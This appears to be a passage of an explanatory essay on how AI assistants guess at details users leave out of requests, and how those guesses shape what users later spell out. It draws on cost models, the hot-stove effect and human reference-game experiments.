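# How an AI assistant's guesses about unstated wishes change how much users spell out

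## What does an assistant do with an incomplete request, and why would that affect the next one?

People describe tasks to AI assistants in ordinary language, and their descriptions tend to be short. Someone who types "book me a flight to Boston on Friday" has left out the departure time and airport, the most they will pay, and whether they need a refundable ticket. Any one of these can determine whether the booking is useful.

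*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a paper on using language models to choose among options with competing merits, gives a fuller statement of one traveller's wishes. The traveller wants a one-way flight from Chicago to New York for no more than $400, strongly prefers a direct one, and would slightly rather avoid Newark. The traveller would ideally leave after 3:30 p.m. on Friday, but if leaving on Saturday, wants the earliest flight available. So even a routine trip involves firm limits, mild preferences and at least one wish that applies only in some cases.

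A *gap* is a detail that the user's request leaves out but that affects whether the result is right. The *specification* is what the user does state, in the request or in standing instructions, which are written preferences the assistant reads every time. Gaps are harder to spot than ambiguities. A careful reader can see that "Friday" could mean this week or next, but when a request leaves out how to handle refunds, nothing in it points to them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that a model can assume a value for something it never asked about and still answer confidently. In a long conversation, everything that follows then rests on that assumption.

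When a request leaves out a detail, an assistant can guess it, ask about it, or leave that part undone and say so. Asked to book a flight, for example, it can buy a seat on the nine o'clock, ask whether the traveller prefers morning or evening, or list the flights and report that it hasn't bought one because it has no price limit. *Gap-filling* means guessing the missing detail and proceeding. The *default* is whatever the assistant does about a detail the user doesn't mention, so a habit of asking is also a default.

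In practice, assistants mostly guess, usually without saying so. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions in three research benchmarks and gave the questions to three "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user something, stated an assumption and went on, or went on without any sign of noticing the missing details. On one benchmark, with every kind of detail removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 74% of runs (GPT-5.4 with search tools), 87% (DR Tulu) and 93% (Tongyi DeepResearch). GPT-5.4 asked a question in 18% of those runs, and the other two in about 1% or less. When the researchers removed only the scope of the question, such as its period or place, no agent asked in more than 2% of runs on any benchmark.

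An assistant may be able to detect a gap in a request even when it shows no sign of noticing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models a thousand factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them, almost never declined, and asked for clarification on about 5% of the ambiguous ones at best. The same models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their detection rates overstate how well they can tell the two apart. The models date from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation or earlier, but the more recent agents in the study by Wen and colleagues still mostly went ahead without asking.

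Developers can change this default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offers a prompt telling the model to flag an underspecified question and then either ask one to three questions or set out two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for a later model, addresses nearly the opposite problem, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear. It suggests a prompt telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on, but to stop before anything irreversible. Under that instruction, an assistant could choose a departure time itself but would still have to check before buying a non-refundable ticket.

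Training can also change which questions an assistant asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measure a question's value by how much the user's answer is likely to improve the best available result. For a picture of a family at breakfast in a furniture catalogue, it is probably worth asking about the wood of the table but not about the food. They trained a small model on this principle with simulated users. In a study with 76 real participants, the trained model asked fewer questions than the untrained one and produced images closer to the target.

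### How one response shapes the next request

The default matters beyond a single booking because the user can learn from it. The process runs in four steps:

1. The user omits a detail. Our traveller says nothing about the time of departure.
2. The assistant responds to the gap by guessing, asking or leaving it open.
3. The user sees how it went, or fails to see. A six o'clock departure is plain on the confirmation, while a non-refundable fare may escape notice until the trip falls through.
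4. The user revises how much to write. After the six o'clock flight, the next request includes "not before ten". After a flight at a welcome hour, the next request leaves the time out again, and the traveller may start to leave out other things as well.

If the assistant asks, the traveller finds out that the departure time matters to the booking. They might then include the time in their next request to avoid another round of questions, or they might learn that they can safely leave it out because the assistant will ask.

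Wen and colleagues recorded the fourth step as it happens after a disappointing answer. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks, and the study collected 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 pairs, the final query added information missing from the first. Of these 176 first queries, 45% lacked the scope of the question, 37% lacked precise terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some lacking more than one. But the study asked participants to check every answer carefully and revise until they were satisfied, and it collected only the conversations in which the first attempt fell short. The figures therefore describe what people add after noticing a failure. They don't show how often users notice one unprompted, or whether users write less after a success.

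People who build products on language models go through a similar cycle. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, developers commonly start with a minimal prompt, watch for behaviour they did not want, and add instructions to prevent it. Some users repair a request before the task is even over. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of the company's coding agent Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions by users served to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude Code also stops of its own accord, and 13% of those stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. (Claude itself did the classifying, so these shares are approximate.)

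The loop depends heavily on its third step, since a user who does not notice a bad guess has no reason to write more. Wen and colleagues found that removing details made answers fit the original question much less well, yet the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery left out the surgery, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score against a checklist for the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon would spot that at once, but an answer about the wrong decade or age group, with equally sound citations, could much more easily go unnoticed.

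What users have learned can also go out of date. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and in its 2025 guide to them it warned customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier versions that they might now have to request it explicitly. In the 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic still advises users not to rely on the model to infer such extras from vague prompts. Smaller updates can also make what users have learned outdated, without any warning. Yang and colleagues tested whether models met requirements that the prompt did not mention, and found that one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text than a version released less than three months earlier.

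### Being good at guessing and being good at following instructions

Suppose the traveller writes "nonstop only" and the assistant books a nonstop flight. Another time, the traveller doesn't mention stops, and the assistant books a nonstop flight anyway. The tickets could be identical, but the traveller learns from the first booking that stating the detail works and from the second that it was unnecessary.

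*Execution accuracy* is the probability that the assistant gets a detail right when the user has stated it, and *guessing accuracy* is the probability that it gets the detail right when the user has left it out. Users have more reason to spell out details when execution accuracy is high, because what they write takes effect, and less reason when guessing accuracy is high. Failures have the opposite effects. A traveller whose assistant ignores "nonstop only" may conclude that there is no point in spelling things out, while one who gets an unwanted stopover after saying nothing has a reason to ask for a nonstop flight next time. A new model may well improve on both measures, so whether it leads users to write more or less depends on which improvement is larger and which one they notice.

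OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, makes a related distinction between misunderstanding a task and making an error in carrying it out. An assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, while one that understands a medical question but gives the wrong dose has made an error in execution. The advice to ask clarifying questions appears under misunderstandings.

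Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on the same requirements. They wrote 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), then built prompts that each stated ten of them, so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. Across three models, accuracy was on average 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out. But in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have gained almost nothing. They did this for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all well behind today's, which probably meet more unstated requirements. I expect the difference between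 format and circumstantial requirements to last longer, because a habit that suits nearly everyone is easier to guess than a condition that matters to a few.

As the researchers put more requirements into a single prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, with drops of up to 19%. If a traveller responds to one bad booking with a page of rules, the assistant may overlook some of them.

### Why nobody writes the complete request

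Users can't avoid incomplete requests by stating everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing instructions to AI systems with contracts. In economic theory, a complete contract would say what each party must do in every possible state of the world. No real contract does this. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 makes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, though the parties presumably did not intend to require delivery in the first case or payment in the second.

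The paper gives several reasons for this, and most fit our traveller. People fail to think of every contingency, such as a storm that closes the airport on Friday. They may also think of one but decide that working out and writing down what should happen isn't worth the trouble. Some wishes are hard to describe, since what counts as "not too early" may depend on the fare, the weather and how the week has gone. And people sometimes leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. For example, a traveller may want to see the prices before deciding what a direct flight is worth.

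Another reason is strategic. One party to a contract may keep quiet about something because mentioning it would weaken its position. Contract lawyers devised the penalty default, a rule that gives such a party a reason to speak. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this problem carries over less obviously to AI, since people do not bargain with a machine over its goals as they do with each other. They were discussing the reward functions that designers write to train AI systems. The same limits on foresight, effort and description apply to everyday requests, although it helps that a user can send another request a minute later.

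Human agreements work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it would bring a charge, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would go straight through it. Language models trained on human writing do pick up many such unwritten terms, as the results on unstated requirements show, which is why short requests can work at all. Much of what users leave out doesn't need to be stated. Pranav M R and colleagues compare a complete specification to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire it depicts, because a prompt that fixed every detail of an image would approach the size of the image. They believe the mistake to worry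 about is leaving out the wrong things.

Writing takes effort, and people try to limit it. Whether a detail is worth including depends on how much more often the assistant gets it right when told than when it guesses.

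## When is it worth a user's effort to state a detail?

Suppose our traveller wants to fly to Boston from the nearer of two airports. Mentioning the airport takes a little time. Leaving it out saves that time but risks a booking from the wrong one. The better choice depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of stating the detail
- *L*, the cost of a wrong result
- *e*, the execution accuracy, or how often the assistant gets a stated detail right
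- *q*, the traveller's *perceived accuracy*, which is their own estimate of how often the assistant would guess right

The traveller has to go by *q* because they don't know the real guessing accuracy.

If the traveller names the airport, they pay *c* for certain, and they still lose *L* whenever the assistant gets the instruction wrong. The expected cost is *c* + (1 − *e*)*L*. If they leave the airport out, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*L*. Stating it is cheaper when

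*c* + (1 − *e*)*L* < (1 − *q*)*L*,

which simplifies to

*c* < (*e* − *q*)*L*.

Stating a detail raises the user's estimated chance of a right result from *q* to *e*, a gain of *e* − *q*. This gain grows when the assistant gets better at following instructions, so requests get longer, but it shrinks when the assistant gets better at guessing. If a new model raises *e* from 0.80 to 0.95 and *q* from 0.50 to 0.80, the gain halves from 0.30 to 0.15. The user then has reason to write less, even though the assistant follows instructions better. Once *q* reaches *e*, the user gains nothing by stating the detail, however much is at stake.

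### The rule in minutes

Suppose stating a detail takes half a minute (*c* = 0.5) and the assistant gets stated details right 95% of the time (*e* = 0.95). The traveller can change a wrong seat online in one minute, but a wrong airport adds 20 minutes of travel.

A traveller who thinks the assistant guesses right half the time should leave out the seat, since stating it has an expected cost of 0.55 minutes and leaving it out costs 0.5. The same traveller should certainly name the airport, where the expected costs are 1.5 minutes and 10 minutes. Rearranging the rule gives the perceived accuracy above which a detail is no longer worth stating, *e* − *c*/*L*:

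| Cost of a wrong result | Leave the detail out once perceived accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | always leave it out |
| 1 minute (the seat) | 0.45 |
| 2 minutes | 0.70 |
| 5 minutes | 0.85 |
| 20 minutes (the airport) | 0.925 |
| 1 hour | 0.942 |

Execution accuracy matters a lot for details where a mistake is serious. If the assistant followed instructions only 60% of the time, the threshold for the airport would drop from 0.925 to 0.575, so even a traveller with only modest faith in the assistant's guesses would stop naming the airport.

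Yang and colleagues measured an average drop of 22.6% for unstated requirements, which gives a sense of realistic values for *e* − *q*. If we read that as percentage points and still assume that stating a requirement takes half a minute, an average requirement is worth stating when a mistake would waste more than about 2.2 minutes. The drop varied widely between requirements. For one it was 93.1%, so stating that requirement would be worthwhile even if a mistake wasted only 32 seconds. Models met many others at least 98% of the time without being told. Stating one of those can add at most two percentage points, which is worth half a minute only if a mistake would waste 25 minutes or more.

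The rule so far assumes that the user spends the time *c* on every request. A preference too minor to mention each time can still be worth writing down once as a standing instruction, because that time is spread over many requests. If the traveller writes "window seat" once in a preferences file and the assistant reads it for the next 20 bookings, the time per booking falls to 0.025 minutes. The threshold for the seat then rises from 0.45 to 0.925, the same as the threshold for naming the airport in a single request.

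Adding a detail can also make the assistant less accurate on the rest of the request. Yang and colleagues found that execution accuracy fell by up to 19% when prompts went from one requirement to 19, which is very roughly one point for each requirement added. Suppose a request already contains ten details, and the user loses five minutes for each one the assistant gets wrong. If an eleventh detail lowers accuracy on each of the ten by one point, the user loses an extra half-minute on average, as much time as it takes to state the detail. Choosing what to leave out can therefore improve the result as well as save typing. When the researchers used an automated search to choose which requirements to state, the resulting prompts had 43% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and higher accuracy than their baselines.

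How often a guess is right also depends on how common the user's wishes are. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) analyses a mathematical model in which the assistant is given the distribution of preferences across the population and produces the output with the best expected fit, based on what the user has told it. Users either do the task themselves, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or choose how much to tell the assistant by weighing the effort of communicating against the mismatch in the result. In the model, people with common tastes say nothing and accept a slightly imperfect result, while people with less common tastes write more. Those with the rarest tastes work without the AI because explaining what they want would take more effort than doing the task. People in the middle of this range end up furthest from what they wanted, because they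 still use the assistant but don't find it worthwhile to correct it fully.

### How experience changes the estimate

Perceived accuracy changes as the traveller sees more guesses. A simple way to represent this is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record:

*q* = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

With no experience, the formula gives an estimate of 1/2. Each correct guess raises the estimate and each wrong one lowers it, by smaller amounts as the record grows.

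A traveller who starts with a 0.5 estimate that the assistant will guess right leaves out the seat even on the first booking, because 0.5 is above the seat's threshold of 0.45. They name the airport, because 0.5 is below its threshold of 0.925. If the assistant keeps guessing right about seats and other small matters, the estimate rises. After 11 correct guesses it is 12/13, or 0.923, and the traveller still names the airport. After 12 it is 13/14, or 0.929, and the traveller leaves the airport out too.

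If the assistant then guesses wrong once, it has 12 successes in 13 trials. The estimate falls to 13/15, or 0.867, and the traveller goes back to naming the airport but still doesn't specify the seat. It would take another 12 correct guesses in a row to bring the estimate back above 0.925. A single failure therefore offsets about a dozen successes for a high-stakes detail like the airport, but doesn't change what the traveller does about a low-stakes one like the seat.

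If the assistant followed instructions only 60% of the time, this traveller would stop naming the airport after one correct guess, because their estimate of the chance that it guesses correctly would rise to 2/3, above the threshold of 0.575.

The calculation depends on the traveller treating all guesses as evidence about one general ability, which is natural. But some kinds of detail are much easier to guess than others, so correct guesses about seats may be weak evidence that the assistant can guess airports. The formula also counts only the failures that the traveller notices.

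### Why caution can outlast its cause

In this example the traveller always leaves something out, and so keeps learning how well the assistant guesses. Someone who states every detail doesn't learn this. If they ask for a window seat and get one, they learn that the assistant follows instructions, but not which seat it would have picked on its own.

This can leave a user stuck with a bad first impression. If the same traveller starts at 0.5 and the first guess about the seat is wrong, the estimate falls to 1/3. That is below 0.45, so the traveller states the seat as well as the airport from then on. If those are the only two details that come up, the traveller never sees another guess and the estimate stays at 1/3. Even if the assistant guesses right 90% of the time, its first guess will be wrong for one traveller in ten. Each of them then wastes an expected 27 seconds per booking on an instruction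 the assistant rarely needs.

A traveller who overestimates how well the assistant guesses doesn't state a seat preference, gets the wrong seat more often than expected, and lowers their estimate. Users therefore tend to correct overestimates through experience, as long as they notice the mistakes, but may never correct underestimates.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the "hot stove effect". A cat burned by a hot stove may avoid cold ones too, and so never learn that they are harmless. Denrell and March showed that anyone who learns by repeating what worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. The bias doesn't require timidity or faulty reasoning. Our stuck traveller develops it while updating by a sensible formula and always picking the option that looks better.

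*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory of the hot stove effect to people who respond to a bad experience by trying something less often, rather than giving it up completely. A traveller who now leaves out the seat on one booking in five will still learn how well the assistant guesses, but five times more slowly than someone who always leaves it out, so the low estimate lasts longer. The paper also lists evidence for the effect from other settings. Psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and finance researchers have used it to explain how much risk executives take. I expect it to apply to requests too, though those studies looked at quite different decisions.

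A similar problem arises when people supervise AI systems. Castro and colleagues describe a 2023 model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person can overrule an AI's prediction before finding out whether it was correct. Such a supervisor may never learn whether the AI is better than they are.

Indirect evidence suggests that people write some instructions they no longer need. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had already published, and found that the models met 65.2% of these without being told. The developers may have been cautious out of habit, but they may also have written their prompts for weaker models or wanted to protect against future changes. Stating a requirement does seem to give some protection. When a model was updated, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share among stated ones.

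Users can escape the trap by occasionally leaving a detail out to see what happens. By their own pessimistic estimate, the stuck traveller would lose an expected seven seconds by testing the assistant on one seat. A single correct guess would raise their estimate of the assistant's chance of guessing right from 1/3 to 1/2, and they would then stop stating the seat. Testing it on the airport would lose them almost 12 minutes by the same estimate, so people have little reason to experiment with the details that matter most. Forgetting can have some of the same effect by accident. Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly, less precisely or with poorer recall, although such people also stay longer with options that really are bad.

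### A model in which effort rises and then falls

The cost rule treats each detail separately. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) instead modelled the total effort a person puts into a prompt. They wanted to know what happens when a better AI model is released, and particularly how much of the improvement comes from people changing their prompts.

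In their model, θ is the AI model's capacity to turn prompts into faithful output, *s* is the user's skill at prompting, and *x* is the effort the user spends. The quality of the result is

*Q* = 1 − exp(−θ*sx*).

With no effort the quality is zero. It approaches 1, a perfect result, as effort increases, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort costs *k* per unit, and the user chooses *x* to make *Q* − *kx* as large as possible. As long as θ*s* is greater than *k*, the best choice is

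*x*\* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*),

and the quality that results is 1 − *k*/(θ*s*). Here is what the two formulas give when *k* = 0.1:

| Capacity times skill (θ*s*) | Best effort (*x*\*) | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

As the AI improves, the effort a user puts into stating details first rises and then falls. With a weak AI, effort achieves little, so the user soon gives up. With a somewhat better one, effort achieves more, so the user puts in more. A very good AI gets close to a perfect result after a little effort, so the user has almost nothing to gain by continuing.

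*x*\* peaks where its derivative with respect to θ*s*, (1 − ln(θ*s*/*k*)) / (θ*s*)², is zero. This happens when θ*s* is about 2.718 times *k*, or 0.27 in the table. Quality at that point is about 63% for any value of *k*. So a user who follows this model will respond to a better AI with more effort while quality is below 63%, and with less effort once it is above 63%.

Jahani and colleagues, by contrast, state in their April 2025 working paper that effort increases with model capacity. But they also assume that *k* is close to zero, which puts nearly all users past the turning point, where effort decreases. With *k* = 0.01, for instance, effort starts to fall once θ*s* passes 0.027. The appendix has the same factor, 1 − ln(θ*s*/*k*), in its expression for the gain from changing one's prompts, so that gain is negative whenever θ*s* exceeds 2.718*k*. The later journal version of *Prompt Adaptation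 as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* says only that optimal effort "may change". It keeps the assumption that *k* is small, but according to a note, the formulas are illustrative and their predictions depend on the shape of the quality curve.

Changing one's prompts can leave a user better off even when the gain in quality from the change is negative. Suppose θ*s* doubles from 0.5 to 1, with *k* = 0.1. If the user kept effort at 3.2, quality would rise from 0.80 to 0.96. If they cut effort to 2.3, quality would rise to only 0.90. They would give up 0.06 in quality, but the reduction in effort, weighted by *k*, is worth about 0.09.

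In the experiments, people using the stronger image generator wrote longer prompts than those using the weaker one. If prompt length is a fair measure of effort, the formula can fit that result only if people using the weaker generator were below the turning point. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people barely minded the effort. The formula may have the wrong form for this task.

The model by Jahani and colleagues also leaves out guessing, since a user who makes no effort gets nothing. Its θ is therefore closer to execution accuracy than to guessing accuracy. Under the cost rule, better execution always makes more details worth stating, because naming the right airport doesn't make the right seat any less valuable. This doesn't always hold in the Jahani model, where all effort goes towards a single result that can't be better than perfect, so progress on one part leaves less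 to gain from the rest. The cost rule seems a better fit for a booking with several separate requirements, and the Jahani model for something like copying a picture.

Once the formula includes guessing, better guessing means less writing in both models. Let *g* be the quality of the result when the user makes no effort, so that *Q* = 1 − (1 − *g*)exp(−θ*sx*). The best effort is then ln((1 − *g*)θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*), as long as any effort is worthwhile. With *k* = 0.1 and θ*s* = 0.5, raising *g* from 0 to 0.5, halfway to a perfect result, reduces the best effort from 3.2 to 1.8.

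### Habit, unnoticed gaps and corrections

In both models, the user weighs effort against benefit with every request. Real users often write what they wrote last time, and they may also misjudge the time and effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people misjudge how much time AI assistance saves them and how hard a task would be without it, and it warns that they may get used to relying on AI even when it saves neither time nor effort. That study was about whether people use AI at all, but a person deciding how much to write has to make similar judgements.

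People leave out details even when they have all of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which hired annotators were given a fully specified instruction to convey through a chat interface. They revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

In ordinary use, users also leave out details that haven't occurred to them, so they can't judge whether those details are worth stating. Yang and colleagues give several examples from a travel assistant. A reminder about visas matters only for international trips, so a developer who tests the assistant on domestic ones won't notice if it's missing. Dangerous suggestions may be too rare to appear in a handful of tests. And it takes some checking to see whether the sights on an itinerary are close together.

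Repeating a request often won't reveal a missing detail, because the assistant's answers may not vary. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on incomplete descriptions of short programming tasks, asking for ten programs each time. Depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved identically on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks. A programmer who reran one of these requests and got a program that behaved the same way might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the description was complete.

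Finally, the cost rule omits that users can often fix a mistake after seeing it. Changing *L* accounts for this. Suppose the traveller can move a booking to the right airport in one minute if they notice the mistake before the day of the flight. If they are certain to notice, a wrong airport loses them one minute instead of 20, and they should stop naming the airport once perceived accuracy passes 0.45, just as with the seat. If they would notice nine times in ten, the average loss is 2.9 minutes and the threshold is 0.78. If they would notice only half the time, the average loss is 10.5 minutes and the threshold is 0.90.

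## Do people say less to a human listener who understands them?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how speakers adjust to a listener, mostly with a task called the *repeated reference game*. Two people have the same set of odd pictures but can't see each other's copies. One, the director, describes a picture so that the other, the matcher, can pick it out. They work through the set several times, in a new order each time, so the director describes each picture repeatedly to the same person. The researcher can count the director's words and check whether the matcher chose correctly.

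Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that descriptions in this game become much shorter as it goes on. A picture first described as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand may end up being called "martini".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, gave eight pairs of students twelve tangrams, figures made from seven simple shapes. None of the figures has an agreed name. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked, and the researchers told them about any mistakes after each of six rounds. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, with the steepest fall between the first two rounds. Matchers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong position.

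Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, quote one pair from that experiment. In the first round, the director said a figure resembled someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other. The matcher asked about a diamond on the right side, and they agreed it was there, using 54 words between them. By the third round, the figure was "the person climbing the stairs", and they needed 11 words. In the sixth, they needed four: "um", "stair climber" and "okay".

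The director can be this brief because the matcher already knows the details, but our traveller left out a departure time they had never mentioned. A closer parallel would be a traveller who explained all their preferences last week and now asks for "the usual flight". That is a *terse convention*, a short form of request that a user relies on because it worked before. The reference game is good evidence of how such conventions form, but weaker evidence of whether people leave out details they have never given.

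In a second study, from 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer found that people shortened their repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder, so practice doesn't fully explain the shortening. Speakers seem to need some sign that a listener has understood before they shorten their descriptions much.

### What a right or wrong answer does to the next description

If the feedback loop works between people, a director should say less about a figure after the matcher gets it right than after the matcher gets it wrong. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) tested this with a much larger sample. The researchers recruited 480 people online and assigned 262 to a version of the game in which every message could be matched to a figure. The computer showed only the director which of twelve tangrams to describe. The director typed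 a description, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both immediately saw whether the choice was right. Each pair went through the twelve figures six times, for a total of 72 turns. The researchers excluded games that broke off early, a few with non-native English speakers, and pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. The remaining 83 pairs wrote about 46,000 words.

Descriptions shortened more after a correct choice than after an incorrect one. The researchers measured each change as the logarithm of the ratio of new length to old, and the estimated difference between the two cases was −0.28 (*t* = −7.2, *p* < 0.001). If they coded correct and incorrect choices as 1 and 0, as is common, a director who would have used 20 words after an incorrect choice would use about 15 after a correct one, or about 24% fewer.

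After a wrong choice, directors wrote more about the same figure when it appeared again, but not about whichever figure came next. In the earlier calculation, the traveller eventually stopped naming the airport because of correct guesses about seats. The directors behaved more as if they kept a separate record for each figure, and a traveller who kept separate records for seats and airports would go on naming the airport. But the game makes it easy to keep separate records, because it presents the figures one at a time and marks each answer separately.

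This is the closest human test of the loop, though it doesn't settle what caused the difference. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they did not control which descriptions failed. An unusually brief description was probably more likely to confuse the matcher, and its director might well have written more the next time regardless of the result. An experimenter could reduce this problem by deliberately making some descriptions fail, however good they were.

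### How people repair a description

Listeners often tell speakers when a description isn't good enough, so speakers don't have to wait for a wrong answer to find out. In the first round of the experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the placements, and on 37% they suggested a detail of their own and asked whether it was right. Sometimes they proposed a different description. When one director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying something, the matcher asked if it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's phrase in the next round.

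As the descriptions became familiar, matchers mostly stopped asking questions, and by the sixth round they asked for more detail on only 3% of placements. Among the online pairs, 75% of matchers sent at least one message in the first round, but only 4% did in the last. About half of all their messages contained a question mark.

In the first round of the online game, matchers chose the wrong figure 20% of the time when they had sent a message and 23% of the time when they had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They may have sent messages mainly about the harder figures, in which case the comparison understates how much messaging helped.

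People can also respond to a failure by being clearer instead of saying more. In *Dynamically adapted context-specific hyper-articulation* (Buz, Tanenhaus and Jaeger, 2016), people recorded spoken instructions for a partner, whose feedback sometimes suggested that a word had been easy to confuse with another. This feedback affected how the speakers pronounced words afterwards. Counting words would not detect that change, or a traveller's switch from "early" to "before 9 a.m.", which is barely longer but much easier to interpret correctly.

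Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that speakers don't give a complete description at the start because people try to minimize the total work done by both partners. A speaker may not have time to find the ideal phrase, or may not know what the listener will understand. It can then take less effort to try a rough description and let the listener ask. This agrees with the rule that a detail is less worth stating when a mistake is easy to correct.

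Hawkins and colleagues found that when directors shortened their descriptions, they tended to drop whole phrases together, such as a clause about where the arms were, and to keep nouns. Directors were also more likely to keep words they had at first used for only one of the twelve figures than words they had used for several. "Rabbit" is a good label if no other figure looks like a rabbit. The director knows all the alternatives, and knows that the matcher does too. But a traveller who asks an assistant for "the usual flight" can't see which flights it is choosing between, and next month there may be two that fit.

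### What happens when the listener changes

The short forms work well between the two people who developed them, but they are often useless to anyone else. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested how speakers deal with this, using 32 groups of three students. In each group, a director described figures to a matcher for six rounds, while the third student was in one of four situations. The third student then replaced the matcher, and the director described the same figures again.

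| What the new partner did during the first six rounds | Words per figure in the last round with the old partner | Words per figure in the first round with the new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director and saw the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Saw the figures and heard everything by video in another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard everything from behind the director but did not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
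| Did an unrelated task in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Directors used more words with every kind of new partner, and how many more depended on what that partner had witnessed. A partner who had heard all the descriptions without seeing the figures needed at least as much explanation as one who had heard nothing. With a completely new partner, directors started at 30.4 words per figure, compared with 40.7 in their first round ever, and got down to 6.7 by the sixth round. Their earlier practice helped them find a first description, but they still had to shorten it gradually with the new partner.

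The students who watched by video had the same information as those who sat beside the director, and the directors knew it. Yet the first round took 128 seconds on average with the video students and 70 seconds with the others. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think speakers are less sure that someone outside the conversation has followed it. How much people say therefore depends on both what the listener understands and what the speaker believes the listener understands. In the cost rule, this belief is the user's perceived accuracy.

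Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, offer a theory of why short forms stay with one pair at first. It builds on a standard model in which a speaker favours phrases with a high value of

(1 − *w*) log *p* − *wn*,

where *p* is the chance that the listener picks the right object, *n* is the length of the phrase, and *w* is how much the speaker minds the extra length. Suppose *w* is 0.05, and "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" (eight words) would work 95% of the time. "Martini" alone becomes the better choice once the speaker thinks it would work about 66% of the time. A stranger may well not reach that threshold, but a partner who has just got it right with a longer description probably does.

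The theory adds that speakers have expectations about what words mean to a particular partner, which change within minutes, and about what words mean to people in general, which change slowly as they meet more partners. With a new partner, speakers fall back on their general expectations and so give longer descriptions. The paper cites a small 2010 experiment with four eight-person groups, in which each member communicated by drawing with each of the others in turn. Members started over with their first few new partners, but with later ones they began to reuse the simplified drawings they had already settled on.

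A convention can also spread from one object to another. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) analysed 151 pairs who played with ten tangrams, five of which came up in every round and five only once. People shortened their descriptions more for the repeated figures than for the others, so fatigue can't explain the shortening. The researchers also tested participants before and after the game on figures they had never discussed, and found that the conventions carried over. So the records that directors seem to keep are not completely separate. A traveller whose assistant has learned what "not too early" means for flights may expect it to understand the same phrase for trains.

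### Which of these conditions does an AI listener meet?

Saying less is fairly safe in the reference game because the partners discover mistakes immediately, both remember the longer description, and they use the short form only with each other. An AI assistant meets some of these conditions, but others only part of the time.

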